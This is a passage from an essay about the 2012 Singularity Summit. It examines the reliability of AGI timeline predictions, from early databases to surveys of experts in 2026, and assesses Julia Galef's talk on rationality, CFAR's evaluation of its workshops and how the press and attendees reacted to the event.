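The database has another weakness that relabelling can't fix. It contains predictions from people who chose to make them publicly, and someone who expects no major advance for a century has little reason to do so. AI Impacts compared several surveys with public statements from similar groups and found that the dates predicted in the surveys were roughly zero to twenty years later. According to AI Impacts (2015), the collectors of the original database made this problem worse by ignoring statements that AGI would *not* arrive before some date.

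A 1972 survey shows how misleading public statements can be. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, although AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% after more than 50 years. The respondents were much less optimistic than the six people whose pre-1980 public predictions are in the cleaned database.

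Armstrong's rule for groups of experts reduced a survey to one median date. AI Impacts found a few surveys entered as single predictions, and Michie's seems to have been one of them. If so, its 67 respondents together counted as much as one person making a prediction alone.

The respondents' predictions were also better than the field's reputation suggests. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of them hadn't yet been proved wrong. The fifty-year date passed in 2022, so only the 42% who expected a longer wait can still be right.

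Muehlhauser found that the public statements also came from a narrow set of people. Of the 65 in the cleaned database, 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Most of the interviews appeared on Less Wrong, which the Singularity Institute had created, and the institute's contractors then collected them. Searchers with different contacts might have found quite different predictions. Muehlhauser took this as a reason not to draw strong conclusions from any pattern in the data, and that caution should also apply to the cluster at 16 to 25 years.

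### What Muehlhauser made of it

Muehlhauser had given his own answer in MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), seven months after the Summit. According to a summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, he thought biased samples made the expert surveys of little use and agreed with Armstrong that hardware trends couldn't settle the date. He concluded that nobody should be confident that AGI would take less than 30 years, or that it would take more than a hundred. This is more cautious than his remark in January 2012 that superhuman AI "is coming this century".

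He also listed events that could upset any forecast, including a change in the incentives to develop AI. In a separate review of AI timelines for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) wrote that this change was arguably already under way when he made the list. Several uses of AI had become good enough to make money, and companies had started investing heavily.

By then he cited Armstrong and Sotala for their summary of when experts perform well. He also suggested a weaker version of their twenty-year pattern, in which people who have no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems impossible without a clear path and anything later sounds overconfident. From a chart of past forecasts, he judged by eye that the median date had moved about a year later for every year that passed.

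Muehlhauser's own 70% interval for the arrival of AGI was 10 to 120 years, similar to the 80% interval of 5 to 100 years that Armstrong gave at the Summit. Muehlhauser was confident that AGI wouldn't arrive within ten years. That prediction has held, because his definition required a machine to match the median worker in 95% of occupations, including manual ones.

### Is AGI still about twenty years away?

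Someone who said in 2012 that AGI was 15 to 25 years away was predicting a date between 2027 and 2037, so that forecast hasn't failed yet.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, whether and when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

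Those dates, 24 and 21 years away, resemble the old habit, but they apply only if AGI arrives this century. The experts gave AGI roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so their overall fifty-fifty date must be later. Their estimates were also widely spread, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Armstrong's pattern concerned how many individuals chose a date in the window, which can't be determined from a group's median.

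Older surveys allow a rough version of the test that the Less Wrong commenter proposed. In a survey published in 2014, some of the most-cited AI scientists predicted when a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Their median answer was also 2050, then 36 years away. A large survey of AI researchers in 2023 gave 2047, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still relied on that survey in April 2026. AI Impacts defines the milestone in the 2023 survey as AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers.

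Over those twelve years the predicted date stayed near 2050 while the wait got shorter, so these experts weren't just repeating "in twenty years". The wait was 24 years in both 2023 and 2026, but three years is a short period, and the surveys asked different people about different milestones. The answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the 2023 survey asked about machines that could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, the median date was more than 69 years later than when it asked about every *task*.

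Other forecasters expect a much shorter wait. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, focuses on the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One forecaster's model gave a 70% chance of this by January 2030, which he lowered to 60% to allow for things the model might have missed. The Automated Coder is an earlier milestone than AGI, which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

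The group's simplest model gets such dates by extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers. One forecaster estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast in mid-2026, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them twenty times as fast. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date in the first half of 2028. Starting from a speedup of 1.2 instead of 2 would add only a year, so the date depends more on whether the doubling continues than on the initial speedup.

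These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, but it might not. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

Headlines can make the dates look earlier still. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported experts saying that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". That is the earliest date they consider possible, and their median could be much later. Using his method, Armstrong would probably have recorded the prediction as 2027 if they gave no other date.

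Individual forecasters have also moved their predicted dates both earlier and later. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026), their dates generally moved earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in the first months of 2026. If they had always thought AGI was twenty years away, their dates would have moved one year later every year.

Forecasters now get some of the feedback that Armstrong said they lacked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly right on tests related to AI research. Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) found that almost everyone had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters were furthest off, while company leaders were only a little too optimistic.

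The Forecasting Research Institute's panel may have made the same mistake. Its members predicted the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. An Anthropic model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May, before the survey closed. This is some reason to think the panel's AGI dates are also too late.

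Forecasts that look decades ahead are much harder to learn from. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to measure how accurate past ones had been but learned little, partly because they were often too vague for anyone to tell whether they had come true.

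## What did Julia Galef argue about rationality, and how was the Summit received?

Galef spoke on the first day, before Kahneman and Armstrong gave reasons to distrust human judgement. In "Rationality and the Future" she argued that people can train their judgement, and that a better future depends on it. This account relies on the talk's published abstract, a short summary and Ben Popper's report for The Verge. *Transcript of Julia Galef's Talk at Skepticon 5* shows that she repeated one passage from the Summit almost word for word at a conference for sceptics in late 2012. The transcript is therefore a good guide to her reasoning, though some of its examples may be new.

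### Built to copy genes

Galef said that natural selection shaped people to copy genes and gave them heuristics, or quick rules of judgement, that worked well enough for this purpose. According to the abstract in the Singularity Institute's newsletter, these rules often fail in modern conditions or hinder people's attempts to be happy and effective. Galef concluded that people should train their brains to serve their own interests instead of those of "ancient replicators". She added that training smart people to decide rationally is crucial to a better future.

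To show what this means for people, she projected a picture of the *Blade Runner* character Roy, bloodstained and holding a white dove. Roy is a replicant, an artificial person whom humans made to defend their colonies. They fixed his short lifespan in advance, and he is near the end of it. He knows this but still feels that his life has meaning and that, "for lack of a better word, he has a soul", as Galef is quoted in Lifeboat Foundation's partial repost of Popper's article. Galef thought science had put humans in the same position by showing that they are "survival machines".

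Unlike Roy's makers, genes have no intentions. *Singularity Summit 2012* quotes Galef as saying that "the genes don't care about us", by which she meant that selection favours whatever spreads genes, whether or not it makes anyone happy. At Skepticon she gave the example of the "hedonic treadmill", on which people get what they wanted, soon grow dissatisfied and want more. If restless people left more descendants than contented ones, selection would have favoured restlessness.

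Galef's main example at Skepticon was George Orwell's story of shooting an elephant in Burma in the 1920s, when he was a young British officer. The elephant had calmed down by the time he found it, and he didn't want to kill it, but about 2,000 people had followed him and he shot it to avoid looking foolish. Galef blamed an ancient drive to avoid looking weak, which she said misfired in front of strangers he didn't need to impress. That last point is doubtful, because his authority as a colonial policeman depended on what local people thought of him. The drive may have served his interests, even though it led him to act against his values.

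Galef pointed out that people now have to make decisions about climate change, pandemics and genetic engineering, and that they barely feel the difference between ten million deaths and a hundred million. Training might correct for that. But it teaches people to pursue their own goals, so better reasoning makes the future better for others only if those goals include other people's welfare.

Galef's own example of Harry Lime, from the film *The Third Man*, shows the problem. Lime sells fake medicine that kills children. He points to the people far below a Ferris wheel and asks his friend how many of those dots he could afford to spare at $100,000 each. Galef used Lime to illustrate how little people feel about deaths seen only from a distance, but his calculation also serves his own ends. Her answer was that people do care about strangers and the distant future, even though genes don't. Many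 do, but it isn't obvious that a course in reasoning would make the rest care more.

### Stanovich's rebellion

The psychologist Keith Stanovich had made much the same argument in his 2004 book *The Robot's Rebellion*. Point of Inquiry's *Keith Stanovich* (2007), an interview about the book, introduces him as a University of Toronto researcher who studies reasoning and reading. At Skepticon, Galef recommended the book as an expansion of her theme and said Stanovich was on CFAR's board of advisers. She ended with his warning that people who don't want to be captives of their genes "had better be rational", but she didn't say whether her argument came from his work.

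The robots in Stanovich's title are people. He compared the way genes control bodies to the way engineers control a Mars probe. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so the engineers can't steer the probe's every movement. Instead, they give it general goals and let it work out the details. In people, fast automatic responses stay close to what once helped genes spread, while slower analytic thinking can pursue broader goals. The two usually agree, but when they conflict, a person can choose the broader goal, as people do when they use contraception even though it doesn't help their genes spread.

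Stanovich also applied the argument to ideas, using Richard Dawkins's concept of memes, which spread because they are good at spreading, whether or not they help the people who hold them. Someone who has stopped serving their genes could therefore still be serving a bad idea. Galef taught a CFAR class, "Epistemic Spring Cleaning", with a similar aim. Participants listed beliefs they had picked up from family, culture or fiction, such as "men don't cry", and asked whether they had good reason to hold them.

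### What makes a goal one's own?

Evolution also produced the goals Galef wanted people to serve, which is a problem for her argument. Love of one's children, curiosity and loyalty to friends presumably all helped genes spread. If the fear of looking foolish is alien to us because of its evolutionary origin, then love should be alien to us too.

Readers of an earlier talk by Galef argued about a related problem in the comments on *Communicating rationality to the public*. One said that reasoning lets people filter their emotional desires and choose which to act on. Another replied that purpose would still come from emotion. Both are probably right, since reasoning can only filter desires that people already have.

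Stanovich's answer is that a goal belongs to a person if it survives the person's own examination, wherever it came from. People have preferences about their preferences, such as wishing they didn't want a cigarette, and they can check whether their desires fit together. He compared this to rebuilding a ship at sea, where the crew has to stand on some planks while replacing others.

This is a good defence of the claim that people's interests can differ from whatever spreads their genes. But it doesn't show that people can judge their interests independently of evolution, because evolution supplied the beliefs and desires they start with. Galef therefore overstates what is possible when she speaks of "self-determination as a species".

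The Summit's organisers feared that people might make an AI that didn't serve human purposes. If genes had purposes, people's use of contraception would be roughly the same kind of failure.

### Are mental shortcuts so bad?

In her abstract, Galef calls the brain's heuristics "fast-and-frugal". The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer popularized the phrase and meant it as praise. He argues that simple rules often do as well as or better than complicated ones because they ignore information that is mostly noise.

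He and Daniel Goldstein asked students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. About 62% of the American students correctly chose San Diego, compared with all of the German students. Many of the Germans had never heard of San Antonio. Large cities tend to be better known, so picking the familiar name worked better than knowing something about both.

Galef accepted part of this, saying that emotional reactions were probably a good guide for deciding whether to run from something on the horizon. She and Gigerenzer would differ mainly over how often modern life makes mental shortcuts unreliable. People can judge a city's size fairly well by how familiar it is, but associating nuclear power with mushroom clouds is a poor way to judge how many people it kills compared with other energy sources.

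Gigerenzer's work is therefore a reason to choose carefully which shortcuts to train away. CFAR seems to have agreed, since MIRI's November 2012 newsletter lists "when to trust your gut, and when to trust your head" among the topics of CFAR's workshop for entrepreneurs.

A technique for catching one bias can introduce another. Galef described a man who hesitated over a job in Silicon Valley that paid $70,000 a year more, because he would have to leave his friends and family. He then imagined already having the job and asked himself whether he would take a $70,000 pay cut to live near them. He wouldn't, and Galef attributed his original hesitation to status quo bias, an attachment to things as they are. But people also tend to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, so the second question may have led him to overvalue the money. He could learn from the exercise that his answer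 depended on how he asked the question, but not which answer to trust.

### Does rationality training work?

CFAR tried to measure the effect of its own workshops. Keys (2015), in *2015 Longitudinal Study*, surveyed people roughly a week before a four-day workshop and again about a year later. Of the 196 who completed the first survey, 135 completed the second. Keys found statistically significant improvements on 13 of 24 measures, when chance alone would produce about one.

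The table gives some of the changes as effect sizes, meaning the average change divided by the spread of scores before the workshop. An effect of 0.3 would move an average participant from the 50th percentile of the original group to the 62nd.

| Measure | Effect size | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help rather than hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
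| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Reasoning puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

The two largest effects are among the easiest to doubt, because participants may simply have learned which answers sounded good. The project measure included a question about planning for obstacles, and Keys pointed out that the workshops taught people that they should do this and should make their emotions work for them.

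The tests of bias come closest to measuring what Galef promised, but they were too weak to show much about whether the workshop worked. Keys gave each question to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards. This kept anyone from improving through practice, but it left fewer answers to compare. On three of the four tests, participants showed no significant bias even before the workshop, so there was no significant bias for the training to reduce.

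The fourth test was a puzzle from a study Stanovich co-wrote. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. 34% got it right before the workshop and 43% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

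The study also had no control group. People may sign up for a workshop when they feel stuck and then recover anyway, much as the cadets in Kahneman's story flew better after an unusually bad manoeuvre. Keys argued that ordinary maturing couldn't explain the results, because conscientiousness normally rises by about 0.03 a year at the participants' age and it had risen by 0.24. That is a reasonable argument against ageing as the cause, but it doesn't rule out this kind of recovery.

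Missing responses are less of a problem. Keys followed up with people from the two most recent workshops until 88% had replied, and the average effect in that group was the same as in the full sample.

Controlled studies of narrower training provide better evidence. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) gave 290 graduate students a single training session on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The students also worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, without knowing that it tested them for this bias. Their course schedules determined whether they did the case before or after the training. Those trained first were 29% less likely to choose the worse option, the one that fitted the initial hypothesis in the case.

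Chang, Chen, Mellers and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that, over four years of tournaments, less than an hour of training made geopolitical forecasts 6 to 11% more accurate than a control group's.

Short training can therefore improve some real judgements. But participants in these studies learned specific skills for particular kinds of task, and Galef wanted people to reason better about everything from their careers to the future of humanity. She knew how hard it is to apply a skill in a new setting. As a statistics student, she had asked several professors whether she should go into academia, and their enthusiasm encouraged her. She realised only years later that her sample included nobody who had left academia.

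Opinions of CFAR's record are mixed. A commenter on *Is there some kind of metric tracking net positive impact* thought that its workshops were good for participants but that CFAR "performed somewhat poorly on its main goals". Those goals came to include reducing the risk from AI. CFAR says its early workshops led many people into AI safety work. Leah, a former instructor, recalls that some colleagues worked there mainly to reduce existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). CFAR (2025) says it was active until 2020 and then fairly quiet until mid-2025.

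### Reactions to the Summit

Few people at the Summit published a reaction, and several of those who did had ties to the organisers. The most substantial independent account is Popper's article "Rapture of the Nerds", published on 22 October 2012. It opens with Galef and Roy. Popper wrote that attendees had paid $795 for a two-day pass and had careers that depended on data, yet the conversation kept drifting towards the unanswerable questions of life.

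Popper compared the event with religion. A first-time attendee told him that Kurzweil's arrival on stage was "definitely a Jesus moment", and Popper thought the institute used fear to win support. He also wrote that he hadn't concluded it was an apocalyptic cult. Some readers in the rationality community complained that he had relied too heavily on one newcomer's remark, and that people would remember the word "cult" and forget his denial. Another reader noticed no factual errors.

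The comparison to religion has some basis, since Galef was talking about where people come from and what their lives mean. But a talk can deal with religious questions and still be right. It would be more useful to know whether attendees changed their minds when they saw good evidence, which one attendee's excitement about Kurzweil doesn't show. Galef at least encouraged them to change their minds. At Skepticon she praised an elderly Oxford zoologist who had long insisted that a structure in cells didn't exist, and who publicly thanked the visitor who proved him wrong.

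The genetics blogger Razib Khan was less enthusiastic about the talks. In *Singularity Summit 2012*, he wrote that the speakers were interesting, but that conference speakers have often given the same talk elsewhere and the questions afterwards seldom add much. For him the point was to meet people, and some attendees skipped every talk and stayed in the lobby. He was right that speakers repeat talks, as Galef did, but the questions to Armstrong exposed gaps in his study. Khan wasn't a complete outsider, as he had told his readers that he was on good terms with many people at the institute.

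For the video *Artificial Intelligence* (2012), The Wall Street Journal's Monika Vosough interviewed Muehlhauser at the event about efforts to create superhuman computers. The interview is evidence of press interest, but not of approval.

Muehlhauser, one of the organisers, wrote in the November newsletter that many people had told him, unprompted, that it was the best Summit yet. This is a biased sample, like Galef's professors, because people who dislike a conference seldom tell its host. He and Khan did agree that the socialising in the lobby was valuable. The organisers had left more time for mingling, and Muehlhauser pitied anyone who had missed it.

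The institute also reported that Galef's talk had brought tears to the eyes of Ethan Dickinson, a volunteer who transcribed the Summit videos. Dickinson was already sympathetic, as he had become interested in rationality through Yudkowsky's fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*.

Less Wrong readers said surprisingly little about the Summit, given the site's close ties to the institute. The day after the Summit, a member started the thread *Singularity Summit 2012, discuss it here* (2012) and asked which speakers had lived up to expectations. The thread drew 17 comments, according to the listing on LessWrong (2012), while a post published the same day about false information drew 113.
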